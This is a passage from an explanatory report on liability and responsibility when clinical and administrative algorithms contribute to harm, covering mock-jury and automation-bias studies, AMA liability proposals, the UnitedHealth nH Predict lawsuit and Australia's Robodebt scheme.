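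The effect of the error rate is harder to interpret when the AI had also missed the bleed. Jurors were given the false omission rate, the share of the tool's "clear" results that are wrong. A low rate would make relying on the tool look sensible, but jurors would also be reminded that the tool misses things, which is a reason for the radiologist to read the scan properly. Michael Bernstein thinks people tend to assume AI "gets everything perfect" and become more sympathetic to doctors once they learn otherwise.

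His team's next experiment varied how often the radiologist read the scan. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, nearly 75% said the radiologist had failed in their duty of care. That fell to 53% when the radiologist had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result. The patient suffered the same harm in both versions, so jurors gave credit for the extra check and did not judge only the outcome. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a second reading would also help a radiologist when the AI had missed the bleed.

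The participants were ordinary people judging short hypothetical cases, and they didn't hear competing experts as a real jury would. But a radiologist who expects jurors to react this way has a reason to go along with the AI's flags, or at least to order another test. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, says the patient then has to go through the anxiety and follow-up care. At the false-alarm rate in the brain-bleed study, deferring to every flag would mean 114 unnecessary follow-ups to catch one extra bleed. That might be worthwhile if a follow-up is a quick look by a colleague, but much less so if it is an invasive test.

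### Following unusual advice

Some legal scholars had feared the opposite problem. Negligence law tends to favour customary treatment, so doctors might be afraid to follow AI advice that departs from it. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* tested this in March 2020 with an American sample, and Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the test in the United States and extended it to Germany. Their German doctors stood in for the medical experts who advise German courts.

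Each participant read about a cancer patient who came to harm after chemotherapy. An AI system had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the recommendation. Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision:

| Doctor's decision | 1,202 US laypeople | 248 German doctors | 1,358 German laypeople |
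|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted advice to give the standard dose | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Rejected advice to give the standard dose | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| Accepted advice to give an unusual dose | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Rejected advice to give an unusual dose | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |

(The paper prints the German doctors' 6.07 as 60.07, presumably a slip.)

The two middle rows show most clearly how well AI advice works as an excuse, because the patient received an unusual dose in both. American laypeople and German doctors found giving that dose more reasonable when the AI had recommended it. German laypeople made no clear distinction. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, all three groups rated accepting and rejecting the advice similarly, although the researchers' test for similarity allowed a fairly wide margin.

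Participants may not have been committing the pie fallacy. They didn't have to divide responsibility between the doctor and the AI, and the hospital routinely used the system. The doctor also had the AI's recommendation before choosing the dose, so relying on it was fair unless there was good reason to doubt it.

### Following wrong outputs

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two kinds of error that automation bias can cause. In an error of commission, a clinician follows wrong advice from the AI despite having information that contradicts it. In an error of omission, the clinician fails to act because the AI didn't prompt them to.

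*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. For each mammogram, they saw a suggestion that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
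|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the ratings right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The AI was simulated, and 30% of its later suggestions were wrong, so the results don't show how often radiologists make such errors with the tools hospitals use.

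A clinician who agrees with a wrong AI may have made the same mistake alone. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists made diagnoses with and without an AI model. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted diagnoses, and the pathologist's final answer matched the model's wrong one in 93 of those 120. Counting all 93 as automation bias would probably overstate it, because the pathologist's unassisted diagnosis had also been wrong in 81 of them. The other 12 changed from right to wrong. Across the whole trial, 477 diagnoses changed from wrong to right with the AI's help.

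Those 12 changes are a small part of the trial, but a substantial share of the cases in which the model could have misled someone. Pathologists were right on their own in at most 39 of the 120 cases, so the wrong output changed at least three in ten of those correct diagnoses. The model was helpful overall, but making an independent reading didn't always protect pathologists from its errors.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology experiment, found that wrong AI advice overturned correct judgements at a rate of 7%. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent but seemed to make its effects worse. More experienced participants relied less on the AI. A study of 223 health professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, found that correct AI support helped a lot, while wrong support made accuracy worse than with no AI at all. The same review reports that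 juniors and non-specialists are more likely to agree with wrong outputs, and that everyone tends to defer more when an output is harder to verify. Showing the AI's reasons doesn't reliably help and sometimes increases trust in a wrong answer.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that hiding the AI's less certain outputs reduced the harm from automation bias among clinicians but led them to miss more cases. Clinicians may need to know that a hidden output doesn't mean the patient is well.

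Doctors also disregard language models that are right. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases with or without access to a model. Those with access scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without access. Models have improved much since then, so ignoring them may now do patients more harm. But a more recent randomised trial, cited in the review for psychologists, found that doctors using an advanced language model showed automation bias when it was wrong, and *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* also found signs of overreliance.

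Doctors may rely on AI differently in a working clinic than in an experiment. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments into their own notes. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had received the assessments from those of doctors who hadn't. This is some evidence against wholesale copying, although notes can look alike whether or not the doctor checked anything.

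### Less checking or less skill?

A doctor who checks less could still do the job properly if they tried, but one who has lost skill can't, even with full attention and the AI switched off. This matters when a doctor uses shared responsibility as an excuse, because the first doctor chose to take less care, while the second may be trying hard and still falling short. The first needs time and a reason to check, and the second needs regular practice without AI. According to Pennic, 88% of the doctors in the AMA's survey worry about losing skills.

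The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancerous. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI polyp detector in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date of the examination. They compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the detector's introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. With the detector on, it was 25.3%.

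All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, with 28 years' experience on average, so it would be surprising if three months of part-time AI use had taken away their skill. To rule out an ordinary drift in performance, Budzyń and colleagues themselves argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much over so short a period. They suggest that people who get used to AI support become less motivated, less focused and less responsible without it. That describes a lapse in attention at least as well as "deskilling".

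The fall may also have had other causes. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have hurried. The study has no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel, which Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers an important gap. The patients also differed somewhat between the two periods. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a fall, but Zhou thinks other differences probably remain. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

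A Norwegian trial has since found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies and measured how often they found a polyp of at least five millimetres before they had an AI detector, while they used it, and after it was removed. (Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.) The six experienced doctors' rate was 28.3% before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the detector. Their rate was 36.3% after it was removed, which was no real change from their starting rate once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

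The Norwegian trial used a different detector and a different measure, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. But it followed the doctors for much longer, and its results for experienced doctors make a fall as large as the one in the Polish study unlikely. Together, the two studies suggest that a short exposure to AI probably doesn't cause lasting skill loss. They can't show what happens to doctors who train with AI from the start.

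If doctors' skills do decline, they must still meet the same standard of care, because the standard is objective. A patient is entitled to a competent colonoscopy even when the AI detector is broken. A hospital that relies on AI every day would then have to make sure its doctors can work without it.

### Who answers when the tool is wrong

Developers often address liability in their contracts. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an Alabama lawsuit over a death involving a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The software developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. Vendors also use indemnification clauses, which make one party cover the other's losses from a claim. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA is now targeting these clauses.

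Professionals disagree about who should be responsible when AI is involved in patient harm. At an AMA panel covered by Medical Economics, one speaker said that doctors who use AI "are ultimately responsible for patient outcomes", but also called for laws requiring developers to disclose what their tools can and can't do. In a European Society of Radiology survey, cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of respondents expected radiologists to bear legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% preferred to share that responsibility with the manufacturer.

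Doctors object that they are liable for tools they can't inspect. The AMA gives the example of a treatment recommendation that looks plausible but is based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the doctor may have no way to verify those inputs. An AI system that sorts patients by urgency could also misjudge a case without the doctor knowing. Yet Johns Hopkins researchers quoted by Bettelheim found that people consistently see doctors as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators, because they assume that the human operator controls the technology.

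This objection is strong when the AI's error is somewhere the doctor can't see, and holding the doctor responsible for it would create a moral crumple zone. It is weaker for the missed bleed, because a radiologist can read the scan without knowing how the AI works, just as a lawyer can look up a case without understanding a language model. The radiologist does need to know the tool's error rate on similar patients and have enough time to disagree with the tool, both of which the developer and the hospital control.

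### Sharing liability without lowering care

In October 2026 the AMA published a framework that gives doctors, developers and health systems separate responsibilities. According to Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, the AMA argues that protecting patients requires each party to be accountable for its own part. In November the AMA called for laws to shield doctors from liability when an AI product harms a patient even though the doctor used it as intended. Developers would have to carry enough insurance and disclose performance data. Hospitals, insurers and vendors that require doctors to use a particular tool would be responsible for the harm its errors cause.

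Whether the shield would lower care depends largely on what "as intended" means. If it means that the radiologist read the scan independently, considered the AI's result and recorded any disagreement, the shield would reward checking. De Chiara and colleagues propose a similar rule, under which the developer pays only if the user supervised the system. If it means only that the radiologist ran the tool on the right kind of scan, someone who approved every output without reading it could still be protected. Under the incentive models, that would be a mistake wherever human checking still matters, as the pathology results suggest it does.

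The AMA also wants "meaningful physician oversight" of AI, as it said when it adopted a policy on the subject in 2026. That demand is hard to reconcile with a liability shield for doctors who didn't oversee the AI at all. Limiting the shield to errors that reasonable oversight wouldn't have caught would avoid the conflict, but doctors who took reasonable care already have a defence to negligence. The limited shield's main benefit might be to spare them a lawsuit, or to protect them from a jury that trusts the AI too much.

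If clinicians were shielded from liability, patients could lose out unless they had a workable claim against somebody else. A malpractice claim depends on whether a doctor acted reasonably, which other doctors can testify about. A claim against a developer may require proof of a fault inside an opaque model. Compulsory insurance ensures that money is available, but patients still have to show that they are entitled to it.

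Duties are easier to assign than damages. Only the hospital can decide that radiologists will read each scan before seeing the AI's result, and give them time for the second reading that impressed the mock jurors. The developer is best placed to measure error rates and warn customers when they change. Neither can read a patient's scan for the radiologist. Because these are different jobs, giving the hospital and the developer more duties doesn't have to reduce the radiologist's.

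Some of this work could currently end up being no one's responsibility. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor the tools' performance, because hospitals struggle to spot faults in opaque systems. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, is asking the US Food and Drug Administration to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. A licence that leaves the final decision to the doctor can also protect the developer, as it did in Alabama, even though the doctor's duty to read the scan has no bearing on whether the developer tested its product.

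## An insurer's prediction tool: UnitedHealth and nH Predict

UnitedHealth, the largest health insurer in the United States, defends itself much as the Alabama software developer did, although its own subsidiary runs the tool, nH Predict. Patients and their families say nH Predict cut short care that doctors had ordered. UnitedHealth replies that its doctors made every decision to stop paying. The company is answering complaints about the AI by pointing to the humans, which reverses the usual excuse.

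The patients were in Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers provide Medicare, the federal health insurance mainly for people over 65. The government pays the insurer a largely fixed amount for each member, so the insurer saves money when a member needs fewer days of care.

### From the doctor's order to the appeal

nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a skilled nursing facility, where people leaving hospital get daily nursing or therapy. It compares the patient with a database of about six million others, according to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, a newsletter by a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry. It also estimates how far the patient will recover and how much help they will need at home.

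naviHealth, the company that runs the tool, began reviewing these stays for UnitedHealth in July 2019, and a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought it the following year. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the process, backed by sworn statements from naviHealth managers. For an 85-year-old woman with a broken hip, it would go roughly like this:

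1. Her hospital doctor orders rehabilitation in a nursing facility. A naviHealth clinician, such as a nurse or therapist, can approve the request but can't refuse it, and refers doubtful cases to a medical director, who is a doctor.
2. Once she has moved in, nH Predict estimates the length of her stay at, say, 17 days.
3. A care coordinator, also a nurse or therapist, uses the estimate to plan her return home and to help choose the date of the next coverage review. The coordinator has the last word on the date.
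4. At the review, the coordinator collects the facility's records and either approves more days or refers her case to a medical director.
5. The medical director decides whether she still needs daily skilled care that only such a facility can practically provide. If not, she gets a notice that her coverage is ending.
6. Medicare's rules give her at least two days' warning and a fast appeal to an independent reviewer. She gets a detailed explanation only if she appeals.

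About 2,000 clinicians do the first four steps and refer cases to about 122 medical directors, who do the fifth. There are about 16 clinicians for each medical director, and the directors see only what the clinicians send them.

### What the 90% error rate measures

Gene Lokken, whose estate leads the lawsuit, was a 91-year-old from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. Potter reports that his family disagreed with the decision to stop coverage and paid for nearly a year of care themselves, until he died.

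The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth kept using nH Predict although it had a 90% error rate. That figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, not the share of predictions that were wrong. According to Potter, only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

If 0.2% of denied patients appealed, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. No independent reviewer would have looked at the other 9,980. The error rate among the 10,000 denials could be anywhere from 0.18%, if all of those were correct, to 99.98%, if all were wrong.

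Patients who appeal are probably not typical. They may have stronger cases, or a relative with time to fight, while others are too ill to try. A reversal also doesn't show whether the software or the doctor made the mistake, because patients appeal the insurer's decision, not the prediction.

High reversal rates are common across the industry. In 2023, Potter reports, Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval. Patients appealed about 12% of those denials and won more than 80% of the appeals, so insurers had to reverse nearly one in ten denials overall. These figures include many services and insurers that did not involve nH Predict. The 90% figure is therefore a reason to worry about UnitedHealth's denials, but weak evidence about the tool.

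The low appeal rate may matter more for care. If only two in every 1,000 wrongly denied patients appeal, these mistakes cost an insurer almost nothing, even if it loses every appeal.

The plaintiffs' other main statistic comes from a US Senate investigation published in October 2024. Riebel, Asp, Morbey and colleagues (2026), in *Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents*, cite its finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. nH Predict may not have caused the increase, because naviHealth took over the whole review process in 2019, with its own staff and procedures. UnitedHealth also points out that the Senate report covers other software, and that naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care hospitals, which also provide such care.

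### The targets said to bind reviewers

More seriously, Riebel and colleagues, the plaintiffs' lawyers, allege that nH Predict's estimates are recommendations in name only and that UnitedHealth disciplines or dismisses employees who depart from them. According to Potter, internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected.

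On a 17-day estimate, 1% is about four hours. If the target applied to each patient, a coordinator would have no room for judgement. If it applied to the average across a coordinator's patients, some could stay much longer than predicted, but only if others left early. That would still be a strange way to decide medical need, because one patient's slow recovery would become a reason to send another home.

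The lawyers also list how long UnitedHealth covered each plaintiff. In the ten stays it covered, coverage ended within about 19 days, and in one case after about eight. They see the similarity as a sign that the decisions were systematic. It could also arise if careful doctors applied the same Medicare criteria to similar patients. People whose coverage lasted longer also had less reason to sue. It would be more useful to compare the day each patient's coverage ended with the day nH Predict had projected.

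### UnitedHealth's reply

UnitedHealth says nH Predict is a planning aid that gives coordinators a rough idea of when a patient will go home, so they can arrange home care and safety equipment in time. Only medical directors can deny coverage, and the company says they apply Medicare's criteria to the individual patient without relying on the tool. It has also agreed to produce documents to show that the directors' pay doesn't depend on how many requests they approve or deny.

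The company's lawyers say in their brief that medical directors "have never relied on nH Predict" to deny advance approval for a stay, but the sworn statement they cite makes this less clear. It says that, from 2019 until May 2023, staff had to run an nH Predict report when they referred a request to a medical director. The company therefore produced a prediction at the point where a denial became possible. The doctors may have ignored these reports or not received them, but the statement doesn't say so.

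### What the court has decided

No court has found that nH Predict denied anyone care. The patients sued in November 2023, and in February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. UnitedHealth had promised in its policy documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions about members' care, and the patients say that software made those decisions instead.

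The case therefore depends on how UnitedHealth decided claims, and the court need not determine whether any particular patient needed more care. Showing that many of the denials were medically correct, or that many were wrong, would not by itself decide who wins.

In September 2025 the court refused UnitedHealth's request to begin with evidence about the named patients alone, as Becker’s, in *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, reports. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, then settled which internal records the company must hand over:

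| Question | Plaintiffs | UnitedHealth | Court so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the tool decide coverage? | Yes, in practice | No, doctors make every denial | Left for later |
| Does the company punish staff for departing from it? | Yes | Coordinators' records are irrelevant, because they can't deny care | Coordinators' and medical directors' evaluation and discipline records must be produced |
| Did it design the tool to replace doctors' judgement? | The development records may show this | No | Records of its development and goals must be produced, but not its source code |
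| Who inside the company oversees the tool? | The members and papers of its AI Review Board are relevant | They are irrelevant | Both must be disclosed |

These are rulings about evidence, and a court can order a company to produce records that end up supporting its defence.

The plaintiffs want to represent everyone whose benefits UnitedHealth denied because of nH Predict, but the court hasn't yet approved the case as a class action. Magistrate Judge Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave them until 31 December 2026 to ask for that approval and said the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

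The plaintiffs also argue that members overpaid for their insurance, because they paid for a review by clinicians that they didn't get. In August 2026 UnitedHealth asked to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which stops courts from awarding damages that would in effect replace a regulator-approved price. *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) argues that the request came too late, and that the dispute is about a missing service, not the price.

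Humana, which also used naviHealth, faces a similar lawsuit. Cigna faces a separate lawsuit over a different system, which its doctors allegedly used to deny claims in batches, at about one a second.

### "A human decided" and "the tool predicted"

In its reply, UnitedHealth explained who had the power to deny coverage, but not why a doctor was looking at a particular patient's file on a particular day.

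Suppose the coordinator for the woman with the broken hip sees the 17-day estimate and schedules a review for day 16. The medical director reads her records properly and concludes that she no longer needs daily skilled care. If the tool had estimated 24 days, the review might have come a week later and she might have had another week of coverage. The prediction can therefore affect how long she is covered, even though the doctor makes the decision.

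That isn't necessarily wrong, since somebody has to choose review dates and Medicare doesn't pay for patients who no longer meet its criteria. But if the estimates are too short for patients with dementia, for example, those patients will face more reviews and more chances of a denial, however careful the doctors are. An insurer can't answer a complaint about this by saying that a human made the decision.

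UnitedHealth has used this answer to resist questions about the tool. It objected to naming nH Predict's developers, saying the request rested on the "faulty premise" that the tool makes coverage decisions. It also objected to disclosing the coordinators' targets, saying coordinators can't deny care. The court rejected both objections.

Saying "the tool predicted" can deflect questions about the humans in the same way. A coordinator who tells a family that the computer predicts their mother will be home by day 17 makes it sound as if nobody chose the date. UnitedHealth hasn't made this argument in court, where it would come close to conceding the plaintiffs' case. But Killoran and Park use the lawsuit as an example of how responsibility can spread across developers, administrators and automated processes until nobody is clearly responsible. A company could produce that effect by using one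 answer for questions about the doctor and the other for questions about the software. If it did so to avoid accounting for its denials, that would be agency laundering, but the evidence made public so far doesn't establish that UnitedHealth did this.

Asking each person about their own work avoids this, because none of them can answer by pointing to someone else's job. The medical director can say what was in the patient's records, the coordinator why the review fell on day 16, and managers what happened to coordinators whose patients stayed longer than predicted. Only the developers can say how often the estimates are wrong and for whom.

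### Records that would show judgement

Whether the reviewers exercised judgement is a factual question, and the company's own records could go a long way towards answering it.

The simplest way to check a review is to record how long it took. Software can log when a reviewer opened a file, which documents they looked at and when they decided. If the allegation against Cigna is true, its reviewers didn't read the medical records for those claims, because nobody can read one in a second. Longer times are harder to interpret, since a doctor could spend half an hour looking for reasons to support the prediction, and an experienced doctor might need only a few minutes for a clear case.

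How often stays end earlier or later than predicted is more informative, but only with a comparison group. If nearly every stay ends when nH Predict predicted, either the tool is very accurate or the staff are following it. Suppose 20% of similar patients whose coverage doesn't depend on the tool leave within a day of its estimate. If 80% of UnitedHealth's patients did so, staff would probably be basing coverage decisions on the estimates.

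The comparison has to use outside data because the predictions can affect how long patients stay. If coverage ends on the predicted date, a patient who can't afford to stay goes home, so the length of stay matches the estimate and the tool looks accurate. Data from traditional Medicare, where naviHealth doesn't review stays, would largely avoid this problem.

Another test is whether the denial rate changed soon after May 2023, when, by UnitedHealth's account, naviHealth stopped running nH Predict reports for advance approvals. A change would suggest that the reports had affected denials, though it could also have come from news coverage of the tool, which had begun that March, or from stricter federal rules, which took effect the following January.

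The third kind of record concerns penalties, and the March 2026 order covers it. Coordinators' targets, evaluations and disciplinary files should show whether anyone lost a bonus or a job for departing from the estimate. UnitedHealth objects that coordinators don't deny care, but a coordinator under pressure to meet a target can refer more patients to the medical directors, or refer them sooner. A lack of punishments wouldn't clear the company, because people who know about a target may meet it without anyone being disciplined.

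These records are more useful together. A high rate of agreement with the tool is less worrying if reviewers had plenty of time and no target to meet. If they had three minutes per file and a 1% target, it would be hard to believe they were free to disagree.

### California's SB 1120 and similar rules

*AI in insurance coverage decisions* (Chipman and Graham, 2026) links the broad range of evidence the court allowed to the plaintiffs' focus on UnitedHealth's contractual promises. It would have been harder to sue an insurer this way if it had promised nothing about who would make coverage decisions. Several governments now legally require insurers to do what UnitedHealth promised in its contracts.

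Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, an AI tool may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may decide whether care is medically necessary, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. An insurer's tool can't base its output solely on data about a group of patients. The insurer must periodically review the tool's performance and let regulators inspect the tool.

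Federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage, so SB 1120 mainly protects Californians with other kinds of insurance. Medicare has comparable rules. A physician or another suitable professional must review a denial based on medical necessity, and since 2024 insurers have had to base such decisions on the individual patient's circumstances. Under guidance from February 2024, which covers almost exactly the situation in the lawsuit, an insurer may use an algorithm to predict a length of stay but can't end coverage based on the prediction alone. It must first reassess the patient's condition.

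Other states use different wording. Texas prohibits insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make an adverse decision "wholly or partly". Arizona requires a medical director to review each denial individually and use independent medical judgement.

All of these rules forbid fully automated denials, but UnitedHealth says a qualified doctor makes each denial after looking at the patient's records, as SB 1120 would require. If the plaintiffs are right that a target influenced the denials, the paperwork could look the same, with a doctor's name on every denial. It is also unclear whether software that helps set a review date has "partly" made the decision that follows.

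SB 1120 doesn't set a minimum time per case or make insurers report how often their reviewers depart from the software. It also doesn't expressly stop insurers from judging reviewers by how closely they follow the software. Reviewers could get around a minimum time by leaving a file open while doing something else. Reporting departures would be more informative, although insurers might then encourage a few harmless ones. The simplest addition would be a ban on tying anyone's pay or discipline to agreement with a prediction. This would remove a reason to defer to the software without telling clinicians how to do their work.

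Enforcement depends largely on regulators asking for these records. In California, the Department of Managed Health Care and the Department of Insurance can request them under their inspection powers. Much of the public scrutiny has instead come from patients' lawsuits. The Minnesota case doesn't enforce any of these rules, because the judge limited it to claims that UnitedHealth broke its own promises. The plaintiffs have still obtained an order for the evaluation and discipline records that a regulator would need to tell a real review from a nominal one.

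## Public bodies: Australia's Robodebt and a British police report

Robodebt is the popular name for an Australian government scheme that compared the income welfare recipients had reported to the benefits agency, Centrelink, with their tax records, and billed them if the two didn't seem to match. The government demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people, often without any official having looked at the case, whereas UnitedHealth can say that a doctor made each denial. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the scheme began in 2015 and ended in 2020, after the Federal Court had found it unlawful.

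Robodebt's software applied fixed rules that officials had chosen, and it mostly did the arithmetic correctly. It didn't use machine learning. Matthias's responsibility gap arises only when nobody can predict how a machine will behave. It doesn't arise here, because anyone who knew the rules could have worked out by hand that they would produce false debts.

Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry. In her preface to its *Report* (2023), reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she described income averaging, the scheme's central method, as "patently unreliable" when used without other evidence.

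### How averaging creates a debt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax records generally gave one total for a longer period, often a year. Averaging spreads that total evenly over the fortnights.

Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar the recipient earns above $100 that fortnight. A woman works for half the year, earns $1,400 a fortnight and claims nothing. For the other 13 fortnights she has no work, truthfully reports no income and receives the full $500. Her employer reports $18,200 for the year, which averages $700 a fortnight.

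| The 13 fortnights on benefit | What happened | After averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | $0 | $700 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $500 | $200 |
| Benefit due in total | $6,500 | $2,600 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | $3,900 |

She owes nothing, but the system bills her for $3,900. The calculation would have been right if she had earned $700 every fortnight. So the method works for people with steady earnings but fails for those with casual or seasonal jobs, who are also more likely to need benefits for part of the year.

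### What the automation removed

Before Robodebt, the Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, used mismatches with tax records as leads. An officer reviewed the case, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, used legal powers to get pay records from the employer. Officers sometimes used averaging when nothing better was available. They did about 20,000 of these reviews a year.

The automated system could start up to 20,000 reviews a week. It sent each recipient a letter asking them to confirm or correct the tax figure online. If they didn't reply, or confirmed the total without giving fortnightly details, the system averaged the figure across fortnights and calculated a debt. No officer had to examine the mismatch first, and the department generally stopped asking employers for the missing records.

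This also meant that recipients in practice had to prove they didn't owe a debt, although the law required the government to establish that they did. Sometimes they needed payslips from five or six years earlier, which could be impossible to get if the employer had closed. Some people had moved house and never saw the letter. The department also added a 10% penalty to many of the debts.

The department treated a failure to answer its letter as evidence of what a recipient had earned, which saved it the cost of finding out. But not answering a letter doesn't show that someone earned $700 in a particular fortnight. The government's argument for the design was that recipients have a duty to report their earnings, some really had been overpaid, and the letter gave them a chance to explain.

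### Legal doubts and what ministers said

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned in late 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. In February 2015 officials told Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to cabinet soon afterwards didn't mention averaging and stated that no legislation was needed.

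More warnings followed. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled that averaging couldn't prove a debt. The department neither appealed nor changed the system. In 2018 an outside law firm gave the Department of Social Services draft advice that the practice was unlawful, but the department never had it finalised. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme lists lawyers, the tribunal, the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the information commissioner among the checks that might have stopped the scheme but didn't or couldn't. Holmes called the scheme a "crude and cruel mechanism", as quoted in Schneider's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

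The people in charge gave her different explanations:

| Person | Explanation | Holmes's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Scott Morrison, social services minister, 2014–15 | Officials told him averaging was an established practice, and that no legislation was necessary | She rejected his evidence about established practice as untrue. He let cabinet be misled by not asking why the need for legislation had disappeared |
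| Christian Porter, social services minister, 2015–17 | He assumed the scheme was lawful because it had been through the usual approval process | That process gave him no rational basis for being satisfied that it was lawful |
| Stuart Robert, government services minister from 2019 | He defended the debts publicly despite his private doubts, because ministers must support cabinet decisions | Supporting a decision doesn't require a minister to make statements he believes are false |
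| Kathryn Campbell, head of Human Services, 2011–17 | The misleading cabinet proposal was an oversight | She knew that it was misleading and stayed silent |

Morrison rejected the findings against him.

Most of these answers help explain how an unlawful scheme got through cabinet and survived for years. Ministers relied on officials, officials relied on earlier approvals, and each could assume that someone else had checked the law, which is the problem of many hands. Whether an answer also excuses the person depends on what they had reason to ask. A minister who had seen only the cabinet proposal might reasonably have believed that no legislation was needed. Morrison had also seen the earlier advice, so he had an obvious question to ask his officials. Robert admitted to having doubts, so he wasn't claiming ignorance.

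Others defended averaging by saying the department had always done it. Even where that was true, an officer had used it as a last resort after looking for better evidence. Using it automatically, and on far more people, called for more care.

### Compensation and integrity findings

Sources differ on how many people Robodebt affected. SBS's *Robodebt referrals will not be pursued by federal corruption watchdog* reports that the government wrongly took $721 million from around 400,000 people, while the prime minister's statement refers to more than 500,000 victims. Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved a class action settlement in 2021, found that the government had wrongly claimed at least $1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about $751 million of it from 381,000 of them. Part of the difference is that some counts include everyone who received a demand, while others include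 only those who paid. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reports that the scheme was also linked to a number of suicides.

The government refunded the money, cancelled the unpaid debts and agreed in 2020 to pay $112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another $475 million. Taxpayers funded all of this, so the settlements compensated victims without holding any particular minister or official responsible for the scheme.

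Holmes put her referrals of individuals in a sealed chapter, and parts of her report went to the Australian Public Service Commission, the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the federal police and a law society, according to The New Daily's *‘Gross betrayal’* (2023). In September 2024 the Public Service Commission announced that 12 current and former public servants, including Campbell, had broken their code of conduct a total of 97 times.

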